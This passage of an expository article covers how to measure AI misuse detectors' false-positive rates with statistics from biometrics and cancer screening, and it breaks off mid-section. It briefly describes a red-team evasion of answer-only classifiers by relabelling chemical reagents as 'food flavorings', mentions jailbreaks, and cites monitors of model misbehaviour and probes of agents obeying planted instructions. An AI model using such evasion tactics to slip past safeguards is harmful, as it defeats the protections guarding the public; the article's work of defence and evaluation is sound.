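# Evaluating AI misuse detectors at very low false-positive rates, with methods from biometrics and cancer screening

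## What misuse detectors do and why false alarms must be rare

A misuse detector is a program that scores requests to an AI model, or the model's answers, and flags those that look like misuse, such as help with a weapon or with breaking into a computer network. Companies that offer large language models train them to refuse such requests, but users keep finding *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get round that training, so the companies also run detectors. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) describes misuse detection as a general ability to tell harmful content from harmless, including when a harmless question is wrapped in a jailbreak.

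Nearly all the traffic is harmless, so a detector that wrongly flags even a tiny share of it can raise far more false alarms than true ones. This is much of the reason detectors are hard to judge.

### From text to flag

Detectors differ in how much of a conversation they score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes detectors of cyberattack requests that score only the user's prompt. Anthropic scores the prompt and answer together because an attacker can tell the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which makes the answer look like cooking advice when judged alone (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). Attackers recruited to test the systems found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against an older design that judged prompts and answers separately, and 2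 in 226,000 against the design that judges them together. The second rate is about half the first, but with so few events the difference could be luck.

The detector then reduces the text to a score. A cruder method is to prompt a general-purpose language model to judge whether the text is harmful and use its yes-or-no answer. Some companies train a smaller language model to produce the score. The option that needs the least computation is a probe, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations. These are numbers the model already computes for every token (a word or piece of a word). A simple probe multiplies these numbers by weights learned from labelled examples and adds up the results to give each token a score.

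The method used to combine token scores into one score for the whole text affects both missed attacks and false alarms. In a long prompt, a plain average dilutes the high scores of a short harmful passage. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore use the highest value of a running average in which each new token counts for half. When Kramár and colleagues tried both methods on very long prompts, the plain average missed 99% of the attacks and the running average missed under 2%. But the running average also flagged 13.6% of the harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5% for the plain average, probably because a longer text gives the score more chances to cross the threshold by accident.

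That line is the *threshold*, the score above which the detector flags a case. How many false alarms a company can tolerate depends largely on what happens after a flag. In Anthropic's design, a probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The system refuses only when the combined score from both is high, which happened for 0.05% of traffic in a month-long trial. The first stage can have a higher false-positive rate, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, because escalation does not frustrate the user as a refusal does.

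OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. A fast classifier picks out content on biological, chemical or cybersecurity topics, and a second model trained to reason about safety policy blocks the high-risk answers. In some higher-risk uses, a detector on the model's activations pauses the answer midway while a separate check runs. Accounts that reach set risk levels may get deeper automated review and sometimes human review, and the company may restrict, suspend or ban them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a procedure in which trained staff assess flagged activity in context and can dismiss it, users can appeal, and the company notifies the police of imminent and credible threats to others. A false alarm that leads to a ban or a police report does much more harm than one that only adds a second of computation.

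Companies sometimes accept many false alarms. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked and rerouted to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that this caused many false positives for legitimate users, which the company accepted because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. A company can do this for one subject but could hardly do it for all traffic.

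### Counting the errors

A harmless case is a *negative* and a case of real misuse is a *positive*. The *false-positive rate* is the share of negatives that the detector flags, and *sensitivity* is the share of positives that it flags. Each threshold gives one pair of these rates, called an *operating point*. Raising the threshold never increases either rate, so reducing false alarms this way usually means missing more misuse.

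An imaginary service will serve as the running example. It handles 10 million exchanges a day, and 1 in 100,000 is misuse. Its detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. One day then looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse (positives) | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless (negatives) | 5,000 | 9,994,900 | 9,999,900 |
| All exchanges | 5,080 | 9,994,920 | 10,000,000 |

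The detector catches four in five attempts and wrongly flags one harmless exchange in 2,000, and the day still brings about 5,000 false alarms against 80 true ones. (The share of flags that are real, here 1.6%, is the positive predictive value.)

The figure of 1 in 100,000 is an assumption, because companies rarely publish how often people attempt serious misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives one of the nearest public numbers, a forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns would contain an answer that breaks the company's harassment policy. That forecast counts the model's answers rather than users' attempts, and harassment is presumably far more common than work on a pathogen. It still suggests that the assumed rate is of a reasonable order of magnitude.

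A false-positive rate of 1% would be excellent in many uses of machine learning, but with 10 million harmless exchanges a day it would produce 100,000 false alarms daily. A rate of 0.05% would produce 5,000. If a reviewer needs five minutes per flag, 5,000 false alarms would occupy about 52 people working eight-hour days, and 100,000 would occupy more than a thousand. A user who has 20 harmless exchanges a day would trigger a false alarm every hundred days on average at the 0.05% rate and every five days at the 1% rate. A biology student would trigger many more than a novelist.

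Published detectors are often nearer to the second rate. Mariaccia and colleagues tested eleven systems on their own collection of prompts and found false-positive rates from 0% to 18.9%. The best system overall was the language model GPT-4 with a simple instruction to classify prompts. Its false-positive rate was 1.5%, which would mean 150,000 false alarms a day in the example. The Gemini probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, which would mean 70,000 a day. Neither detector would be tolerable at this scale if it were used alone and every flag led to a refusal.

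### The limits of accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a detector classifies correctly. In the running example it is 99.95%. A program that never flags anything is useless, yet its accuracy is higher, at 99.999%, because it errs only on the 100 positives.

Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and the share of negatives not flagged, fixes that fault but still changes little when false alarms increase greatly. In the example, raising the false-positive rate to 1% multiplies the false alarms by twenty but lowers balanced accuracy only from 89.98% to 89.5%.

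The more common summary starts from the *ROC curve* (short for receiver operating characteristic), which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under this curve is the AUROC, and it equals the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of a positive and S⁻ is the score of a negative. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that the formula contains no threshold. It averages over all pairs of a positive and a negative. The part of the curve with false-positive rates below 0.1% covers a thousandth of its width, so it can contribute at most 0.001 to the AUROC.

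Two hypothetical detectors illustrate the consequence. Detector A scores 80% of the positives above every negative, and scores the other 20% as if they were random negatives. Detector B is in effect a topic filter. It scores 80% of the negatives below every positive because they concern other subjects, but it cannot distinguish the remaining 20% from misuse. Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

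| False-positive rate | Sensitivity of A | Sensitivity of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80.0% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 80.2% | 5% |
| 20% | 84% | 100% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, A catches 80 of the day's 100 attempts and B catches one every two days. B is still the better first stage in a system that can escalate a fifth of its traffic, because it misses no attempts at that rate. AUROC doesn't show these differences, since it is 0.90 for both detectors.

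Real detectors show the same gap, though less clearly. Gao tested a probe on AI agents that had read planted instructions, to predict whether they would obey. The AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold fixed in advance for 5% false alarms, the probe detected none of the 38 positive cases. However, the AUROC was for single attempts while the alarms were for groups of ten attempts at the same task, and 38 cases fell short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set. On two other benchmarks, detectors that combined activations with the visible text had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, with sensitivities of 64% and 72% at the 5% setting. The higher AUROC came with the lower sensitivity, though on different data. All these sensitivities are for thresholds set for 5% false alarms, a hundred times the rate in the running example.

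The best-known argument against average measures comes from privacy research. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) studies attacks that guess whether a given record was in a model's training data. It compares two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Their average accuracy is the same, but the first is a serious breach of privacy and the second is practically worthless. A simple real attack with 60% balanced accuracy identified no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The paper recommends reporting sensitivity at a fixed low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, along with the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which give each factor of ten equal space.

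Alignment researchers, who build detectors of deception and other misbehaviour by the models themselves, have also been urged to report sensitivity at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5% and to plot the ROC curve on logarithmic axes. Part of the reason is practical. Once several detectors all have AUROCs around 0.99, that figure no longer distinguishes them. Nor can researchers compare a new detector with an older one if the older one's published curve squeezes the low-false-positive region against the left edge.

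But the result at a single operating point is noisy, because at a false-positive rate of 0.1% a handful of harmless examples can change it. Anthropic's early work on probes therefore used a compromise, the area under the curve between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, with those rates on a logarithmic scale. When the area is scaled so that a perfect detector scores 1, detector A scores about 0.80 and detector B about 0.11. This measure separates them well, but half its weight falls on rates between 1% and 10%, at which few companies would refuse requests.

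Kramár and colleagues instead combine the errors in a weighted sum, in which the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as the miss rate on attacks. In the running example, a tenth of a percentage point of false positives is 10,000 exchanges a day, while one percentage point of sensitivity is a single attempt. Even with the weight of ten, 10,000 more false alarms therefore raise the sum only as much as one more missed attempt.

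### Two older fields with the same problem

Biometric systems recognize people by traits such as their faces, fingerprints and irises. They work by comparing two samples, such as a passport photograph and the face of the person at the gate. Software turns each sample into a list of numbers, computes how similar the lists are, and declares a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between different people in which the software declares a match.

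The false match rate must be low because a search can involve so many comparisons. Searching for one face among a million photographs takes a million comparisons, nearly all of them between different people. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the search would return about a thousand strangers, and at one in a million it would return about one. Unlocking a phone takes far fewer comparisons, but a false match there lets an intruder in.

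Cancer screening tests people without symptoms, and a positive result leads to further scans or a biopsy rather than a diagnosis. Suppose that 500 of 100,000 people screened have the cancer. A false-positive rate of 1% then sends 995 healthy people for follow-up, nearly twice the number who have the cancer. The acceptable rate depends on what the follow-up involves. Breast screening programmes accept a false-positive rate of several percent because a second set of images resolves many of the positive results. Developers of blood tests for many cancers at once aim for less than 1% because a positive result can lead to a search of the whole body.

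The vocabularies correspond as follows:

| Misuse detection | Biometrics | Cancer screening |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Comparison of two different people ("non-mated" or "impostor") | Person without cancer |
| Positive | Comparison of a person with himself or herself ("mated" or "genuine") | Person with cancer |
| Flag | Match | Positive test result |
| False-positive rate | False match rate | One minus specificity |
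| Sensitivity | One minus the false non-match rate | Sensitivity |

Some of these terms are confusing. Doctors use "positive" for the test result, but in the table's first column it means that the misuse is real, whether or not the detector flagged it. Papers on AI often call sensitivity "recall" or "true-positive rate". They also report refusal rates on live traffic, which are *flag rates*, meaning the share of all traffic that the detector flags, rightly or wrongly. In the running example, the flag rate is 0.0508% and the false-positive rate is 0.05%, but the difference is negligible only while misuse is as rare as the example assumes.

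## How many harmless examples a claimed rate requires

The running example assumes a false-positive rate of 0.05%. A company can only estimate its detector's true rate, by running the detector on a sample of harmless examples and counting the false alarms. When the rate is low, the count is small and depends heavily on chance. On 1,000 harmless examples, a detector with a true rate of 0.05% has a 61% chance of raising no false alarms. A detector with a true rate of 0.2%, four times as high, has a 14% chance. A test that finds no false alarms in 1,000 examples therefore can't reliably distinguish a service with 5,000 false alarms a day from one with 20,000.

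People who test biometric systems choose sample sizes with two rules of thumb, the rule of 3 and the rule of 30. Both assume that the examples are independent, meaning that a false alarm on one doesn't make a false alarm on another more likely.

### The rule of 3

Suppose that the true false-positive rate is p and that the test contains n independent negatives. Each negative escapes a flag with probability 1 − p, so all of them escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls as p rises. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which it has fallen to 5%:

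(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If the true false-positive rate were above 3/n, a test on n harmless examples would have less than a 5% chance of producing no false positives. The 95% confidence level describes the method over many tests, so a tester who always computes the bound this way will set it below the true rate at most 5% of the time.

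If a detector flags none of n harmless examples, the exact 95% upper confidence bound on its false-positive rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n. In *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, Iyer (2015), a statistician at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), considers the approximation satisfactory for about 30 or more examples. Iyer also gives the numerators for other confidence levels: 2.3 for 90%, 4.6 for 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% therefore takes a little over twice as many examples, while lowering the claimed rate from 0.05% to 0.005% takes ten times as many.

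Supporting a claimed false-positive rate of 0.05% requires at least 3/0.0005 = 6,000 harmless examples with no false alarms. A detector with a true rate of exactly 0.05% would average three false alarms on a test of that size and pass only 5% of the time. A detector with a true rate of 0.01%, five times better than the claim, would pass 55% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, the true rate must be below about 1 in 57,000.

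### The rule of 30

The second rule is that a test must produce at least 30 errors for us to be 90% confident that the true rate is within about 30% of the observed rate. For example, 30 false alarms in 60,000 negatives give an estimate of 0.05%, with a range from roughly 0.035% to 0.065%.

A count of rare, independent events varies from test to test with a standard deviation of about the square root of its average. With k false positives, the relative uncertainty in the measured rate is therefore about 1/√k, and a 90% interval extends 1.645 times that far in each direction. For k = 30, the interval is about ±30% of the measured rate, since 1.645/√30 = 0.30. Adding harmless examples narrows this interval only by producing more false positives, so a low rate takes many examples to measure.

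Greater precision requires many more harmless examples. In Iyer's table, a margin of 20% requires 73 errors and a margin of 10% requires 276, again with 90% confidence. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it would take about 552,000 harmless examples to get 276 errors.

Iyer warns against reading the rule as an instruction to test until 30 errors appear, because the tester then can't know the size of the test beforehand. To set the test's size, the tester should instead divide 30 by the rate the detector is supposed to achieve. The table shows the result for five rates, along with the number of false alarms each would cause in the running example of 10 million exchanges a day.

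| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Negatives under the rule of 3 (no errors) | Negatives under the rule of 30 (about 30 errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |

A busy service has plenty of text, but confirming that it is harmless can take a long time. The service in the example handles 60,000 exchanges in under nine minutes. Checking them all would take 5,000 hours if someone had to spend five minutes reading each one.

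### Where the rules come from

The rule of 3 comes from general and medical statistics. Iyer lists among its sources a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* on how to interpret a count of zero. He traces the rule of 30 to *NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, a paper from 2000 by Doddington, Przybocki and colleagues on testing programs that recognize people by their voices.

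Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, gave the two rules together as lower limits on the size of a biometric test, but called both over-optimistic because biometric errors have more than one source of variation. The international standard for biometric testing later adopted the rules. The edition that Iyer quoted in 2015 required testers to collect more attempts than the relevant rule's minimum. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), is less strict. It explains the rules in a non-mandatory annex on test size, and its main text permits their use but warns that they overstate confidence.

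The annex also gives the bound for 90% confidence as 2/n, whereas Iyer gives 2.3/n. A bound of 2/n provides only about 86% confidence.

### Supporting a claim when there are some false alarms

Passing the second rule doesn't imply passing the first. A company that observes 30 false alarms in 60,000 negatives has estimated a rate of 0.05%, but the true rate could easily be somewhat higher, so the company hasn't shown that it is at most 0.05%. According to ISO/IEC, 30 errors in n negatives support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most 41/n, which here is 0.068%. To support a claim of 0.05% with 30 errors, the company would need 82,000 negatives.

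The same annex divides possible test results into three regions, in which the data support the claim, refute it or do neither. For a claimed rate of 0.05% tested on 6,000 negatives, zero false alarms support the claim, seven or more refute it, and one to six are inconclusive. On 60,000 negatives, up to 20 false alarms support the claim and 40 or more refute it. The inconclusive region is still wide, at 21 to 39, but a detector whose true rate is clearly below the claimed rate will rarely produce a result in it.

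This is the main advantage of a larger test for an honest developer. The next table covers a detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.02%, whose developer wants to claim a rate of at most 0.05%. If the detector passes, every design in the table gives 95% confidence in that claim.

| False alarms allowed | Negatives needed | Chance that this detector passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 30% |
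| 1 | 9,500 | 43% |
| 5 | 21,100 | 75% |
| 10 | 34,000 | 92% |
| 20 | 58,200 | 99% |

With the smallest test, which uses 6,000 harmless examples, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.02% would fail to prove a claim of 0.05% seven times in ten. Repeating the test with new examples after a failure raises the risk of passing a detector that is no better than 0.05%. That risk is 5% with one attempt, nearly 10% with two, and 23% with five. The developer therefore has to fix the number of harmless examples and the number of permitted errors before the test, and count every attempt.

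### Intervals around a small count

A reader of a published result usually has the count and wants to know what range of true rates it allows. The usual textbook interval, based on the normal distribution, is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the observed rate and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. The term under the root is the estimated variance of the observed rate. If the test has produced no false alarms, p̂ is zero, the variance is zero, and the interval runs from zero to zero. It has the same width whether the test contained ten examples or ten million. The mistake is to use the observed rate as if it were the true one when estimating how much luck was involved. A detector with a true rate of zero would indeed never vary, but a clean test doesn't prove that the true rate is zero.

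Very small counts cause a milder problem, an interval that extends below zero. ISO/IEC refer testers to the rule of 3 when there are no errors. When an interval extends below zero, they suggest the bootstrap, which draws many new samples at random from the observed data. The bootstrap doesn't help when a test has no false alarms, because every sample drawn from the data also has none, and the interval again has zero width.

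The *Clopper–Pearson* or exact interval avoids the approximation by using the binomial distribution. If a test produces k false alarms, the upper end of the 95% interval is the rate at which k or fewer false alarms would have a 2.5% probability, and the lower end is the rate at which k or more would have that probability. The method guarantees at least 95% coverage, but because counts are whole numbers, coverage is usually higher and the interval wider.

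Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, applied this interval to a related problem, bounding the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. In one setting they sampled no harmful answers, and the lower bound stayed at zero. In another they found four, and the bounds jumped each time one appeared. They regard a lower bound of zero as a serious shortcoming, because they want to prove that a model is at least somewhat dangerous. It matters little for false alarms, because a company must establish the upper bound.

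Published upper bounds for a sample with no false positives can differ slightly because they allocate the 5% error probability differently. A two-sided 95% interval splits it between the two ends, which makes the upper end about 3.7/n. The rule of 3 puts the whole 5% at the upper end, which gives about 3/n. A claim of "at most 0.05%" needs only the upper end, so the one-sided version is appropriate, but a paper should state which one it uses.

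The *Wilson interval* is a compromise that is simple to compute. It keeps the normal approximation but calculates the variance from each candidate true rate p, so that the interval contains every p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

When p̂ is zero, this interval has an upper end of 3.84/(n + 3.84) instead of zero. Its coverage is close to 95% on average but can fall below 95% for particular rates, whereas the exact interval's coverage is always at least 95%.

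| False alarms | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6,000 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.064% | 0% to 0.061% |
| 3 of 6,000 | −0.007% to 0.107% | 0.017% to 0.147% | 0.010% to 0.146% |
| 30 of 60,000 | 0.032% to 0.068% | 0.035% to 0.071% | 0.034% to 0.071% |

The three methods nearly agree by 30 errors, but with only three errors, the normal approximation understates the upper end of the interval by more than a quarter. The upper end determines how many false alarms a company must be ready for. The exact interval seems the better default for a safety claim, though the choice between it and Wilson's matters much less than avoiding the normal approximation.

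### Telling 0.05% from 0.1%

In the running example, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% raises 5,000 more false alarms a day than one with a rate of 0.05%. The number of harmless examples needed to detect that difference depends on whether the test compares a detector with a fixed limit or with another detector.

In the fixed-limit case, a company wants to show that its detector's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, and the true rate is 0.05%. With about 19,500 harmless examples, the detector can raise up to 12 false alarms and still have an upper bound under 0.1%. It will raise about 10 on average and pass roughly four times in five.

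Comparing two detectors takes more, because both rates are now uncertain. Suppose that each detector has its own sample of n negatives, and that the tester wants an 80% chance of finding a difference at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula for small rates p₁ and p₂ is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)²

To distinguish a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.05% from one with a rate of 0.1%, a tester needs about 47,000 harmless examples for each detector, or 94,000 in all. The tester would then expect about 24 false alarms from the first detector and 47 from the second.

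Running both detectors on the same negatives requires far fewer examples. Each example tests both detectors, so 47,000 are enough in total. The number needed falls further because the detectors' mistakes overlap. Some harmless texts, such as a chemistry teacher's question about explosives, are likely to trigger any detector. A sample that happens to contain many such texts raises both false-positive counts, so the effect cancels out when the detectors are compared. Only the examples on which they disagree help show which is better.

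The formula then uses the share of negatives that exactly one of the two detectors flags, in place of p₁ + p₂. If the worse detector shares half of the better one's false alarms, this share is 0.1%, and the tester needs about 31,000 negatives. On average, eight of them would trigger both detectors, eight only the better one, and 23 only the worse one. McNemar's test is based on the fact that if both detectors had the same false-positive rate, each of the 31 disagreements would be equally likely to come from either detector, so a split of 8 to 23 would be unlikely. If the worse detector shares four fifths of the better one's false alarms, about 22,000 negatives are enough, though with only 15 disagreements the approximation becomes rough.

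Readers can make such a comparison only if a paper reports the decision on each example, or at least the number of disagreements, and not just two separate totals.

### The Gemini probe study

Kramár and colleagues' study of probes for Google's Gemini has one of the larger harmless test sets in the field, with 33,132 short prompts from ordinary use and 812 very long ones, most of them near the model's limit of about a million tokens. Because there are so many more short prompts, the test set can support claims of much lower false-positive rates on short prompts than on very long ones.

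Zero false alarms on the short prompts would have supported a claimed false-positive rate of 0.009%, and a detector with a true rate of 0.05% would raise about 17. By the rule of 30, the set is large enough to measure rates of about 0.09% and above to within 30%. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of the prompts, or about 230, so the margin of error is about 0.1 percentage points and the probe's true rate on such prompts is certainly far above 0.05%.

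An appendix gives results for stricter thresholds, which the researchers chose by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic fifty times as heavily as a missed attack. At these thresholds, one probe flagged 0.04% of the short prompts and another flagged 0.05%, which is in the range needed for the running example. But these percentages are based on only about 13 and 17 flagged prompts. The 95% upper bounds are about 0.06% and 0.08%, so neither result supports a claim of 0.05%, and the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. The trade-off for the lower rates was that the two probes missed 21% and 24% of the short attacks, and a larger share of the attacks spread over several turns.

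The long prompts support much weaker conclusions. Each false alarm among 812 prompts adds 0.12 percentage points, so the measured rate cannot fall between zero and 0.12%. One probe in the main results, which learns how much weight to give each token, flagged none of them, but it also missed 88% of the long attacks. The exact upper bound on its false-positive rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/812) = 0.37%. If all the traffic in the running example consisted of such prompts, that bound would allow up to 37,000 false alarms a day.

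The selected probe flagged 10 of the 812 long prompts (1.23%). The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 2.3%, so the upper bound is nearly four times the lower.

The study has the fewest examples of *hard negatives*, harmless requests that closely resemble misuse, such as a question about how a past data breach worked. Its false-positive estimates are therefore least certain for the users whom a cyberattack detector is most likely to flag by mistake. The published percentages are consistent with sets of 149 single prompts and 61 conversations. Several probes had no false alarms on the conversations at the stricter thresholds, but with 61 examples, the upper bound on the false-positive rate is 4.8%.

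### Error bars that measure different things

The study shows 95% error bars when it compares methods by their overall weighted error, but the bars for probes and for language models measure different kinds of uncertainty. A probe's training starts from random numbers set by a *seed*, so different seeds produce somewhat different probes. Kramár and colleagues trained 100 versions of each type of probe and kept the one that did best on a separate validation set. To calculate the error bars, they fitted a smooth distribution to the 100 pairs of validation and test results and drew 20,000 artificial batches of 100 from it. They then picked the one with the best validation result in each batch and measured how much the test error varied among those picks. These bars show how much the result might have differed with another 100 seeds.

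The researchers had no training to repeat for the language models, and they ran each model once with its randomness switched off. The error bars come from the normal approximation to the binomial distribution and show how much the result might have differed with another set of test prompts.

The paper explains this, and each method suits the uncertainty it is meant to capture, but the bars appear side by side in one chart, so readers will probably compare them. Doubling the number of test prompts would shrink the language models' bars by about 30% but would not systematically shrink the probes' bars. The probes' bars leave out the uncertainty that comes from which prompts are in the test set, including the factor of nearly four in the selected probe's rate on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues argue that the choice of seed matters more than test-set noise at their test sizes. That may well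 be true of the overall error, which combines nine test sets, but it can't be assumed for a false-positive rate that rests on ten prompts or none.

The same limitation affects the study's comparisons between probes. The researchers calculated how often one type of probe beats another by resampling the seeds while keeping the test prompts fixed. A frequency of 1.0 therefore means that the winner would win again on these prompts with other seeds. A fuller analysis would resample seeds and prompts together, using the same resampled prompts for every detector to keep the advantage of a shared test set.

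### Test sizes in other detector papers

Other detector papers from 2026 use far fewer harmless examples. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models as monitors of other models' misbehaviour, such as cheating on a task or writing insecure code. This differs from detecting misuse by users, but the statistics of false alarms are the same. The benchmark has 1,505 harmless cases, each paired with a case of misbehaviour on the same task. If a monitor raised no false alarms on these cases, the upper bound on its false-positive rate would be 0.20%. Each of the benchmark's three categories has between 438 and 586 harmless cases, so the bound for a single category would be between 0.5% and 0.7%.

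Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, present a detector that reads the probabilities a model assigns to the first word of its answer. For the main test of wrongful refusals, they drew 500 prompts from each of three public collections: exam questions, school mathematics problems and general instructions. They used a fourth harmless collection to build the detector and rightly left it out of the test. If the detector flags none of the 500 prompts from one collection, the result supports a claim that the false-positive rate on that kind of prompt is at most 0.6%. If it flags none of the 1,500 prompts from all three, the bound falls to 0.2%, but only for traffic that contains the three kinds of prompt in equal parts.

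Samples of this size are large enough to reveal gross failures. On one model, two older defences raised the number of refused exam questions from 1 in 500 to 372 and 393, an increase that is clear without a confidence interval. The starting figure is much less informative, because the observed rate is 0.2% but its upper bound is 0.9%.

Some papers don't report a false-positive rate in their main results. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) compares detectors by F1, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, averaged over the harmful and harmless classes. It compares detectors on the same test examples and uses a paired bootstrap to judge the differences. But F1 mixes false positives with false negatives. The best score for the paper's detector on a collection of jailbreaks is 98.4 out of 100. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless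 prompts, that score would be consistent with any false-positive rate from zero to about 3%.

The table gives the lowest false-positive rate one could claim from each harmless test set, which is the 95% upper bound if the detector raises no false alarms. The last column shows how many false alarms a day that rate would produce in the running example.

| Source | Harmless test set | Negatives | Upper bound with no false alarms | False alarms a day at the bound |
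|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | Short ordinary prompts | 33,132 | 0.009% | 900 |
| Yang and colleagues | All harmless cases | 1,505 | 0.20% | 20,000 |
| Lee and colleagues | Three collections pooled | 1,500 | 0.20% | 20,000 |
| Kramár and colleagues | Long ordinary prompts | 812 | 0.37% | 37,000 |
| Lee and colleagues | One collection | 500 | 0.60% | 60,000 |

Claiming a false-positive rate of 0.05% requires at least 6,000 harmless examples, and only Google's set of short prompts has more than that. Measuring such a rate to within 30% requires 60,000, and none of the sets is that large.

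## What counts as one test

The minimum of 6,000 harmless examples for a claim of 0.05% holds only if every example is a separate test. In biometrics, treating every comparison as a separate test can overstate the number of tests about a thousandfold. A test of 1,000 people with one photograph each yields 1,000 × 999/2 = 499,500 pairs of different people. If none of the pairs match, the rule of 3 appears to support a false match rate of at most 0.0006%. But every person appears in 999 pairs, and a tester can form only 500 pairs in which nobody appears twice. With 500 pairs, the rule supports only a limit of 0.6%. Iyer warns that the rule of 30 likewise has no mathematical justification when a test reuses people.

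Limiting each person to one comparison would leave only 500 pairs and waste most of the data. According to ISO/IEC, comparing everyone with everyone gives a smaller uncertainty, even though the comparisons aren't independent. The 499,500 pairs are therefore equivalent to more than 500 independent pairs but fewer than 499,500, and the tester has to estimate the number.

### The biometric zoo

Pairs that share a person are not independent tests, because the software confuses some people with others far more often than average. If one of a person's 999 pairs produces a false match, each of the other 998 is more likely to produce one too.

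*Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves* (Doddington, Liggett and colleagues, 1998) defined four types of speaker, which researchers now call the biometric zoo. Sheep are the ordinary majority. Goats are hard to recognize and cause a disproportionate share of the misses. Lambs and wolves both raise the false match rate. Lambs are easy to imitate, so other people's samples often match their stored records, while wolves are good at imitating, so their samples often match other people's records.

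The researchers looked for these types in telephone recordings from a 1998 NIST evaluation. One system compared recordings with the stored voices of about 240 women, which gave nearly 400,000 comparisons between different speakers. The scores depended on both whose recording and whose stored voice the system was using, and both effects were significant at the 1% level. The paper also cites the previous year's evaluation, in which the false-alarm rate at the same miss rate varied by a factor of nine between random selections of speakers. A tester who drew only one selection could have reported a rate several times too low.

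The types are probably not distinct groups. Doddington and colleagues thought people more likely vary along a continuum, and they could not rule out that the speakers' telephones caused some of the differences. *The Biometric Menagerie* (2012), a study of iris images, found that the boundaries between the types are unstable and depend on the recognition system's settings as well as on the people. A list of wolves for one system may therefore be of little use for another.

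### Variance when pairs share people

Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, give a formula for the variance of a false match rate when a test compares everyone with everyone. Let G be the number of people and q̂ the observed rate. Let Y₁₂ be the result for persons 1 and 2, which with one photograph each is 1 for a false match and 0 otherwise. Then

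Var(q̂) = [2/(G(G − 1))] × Var(Y₁₂) + [4(G − 2)/(G(G − 1))] × Cov(Y₁₂, Y₁₃)

The Var(Y₁₂) term is the variance of one pair's result divided by the number of pairs, and it would be the only term if the pairs were independent. The covariance term measures how much the results of two pairs vary together when they share a person, here person 1.

If r is the correlation between two such pairs, the covariance term multiplies the variance by 1 + 2(G − 2)r. With 1,000 people, a correlation of 0.01 multiplies it by about 21. The 499,500 pairs then give the same precision as about 23,800 independent pairs, which is their *effective sample size*. The correlation can be at most one half, because two people contribute equally to each result, and at one half the effective sample size is exactly 500.

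The number of pairs in a test grows with the square of the number of people, but the covariance term shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of people, so it eventually makes up most of the variance. In Fogliato and colleagues' simulations, confidence intervals that ignored the dependence between pairs therefore became less reliable as the test got larger.

The effect depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose a test of 1,000 people produces 50 false matches, a rate of 0.01%. The table applies the formula to three ways those 50 false matches could be distributed.

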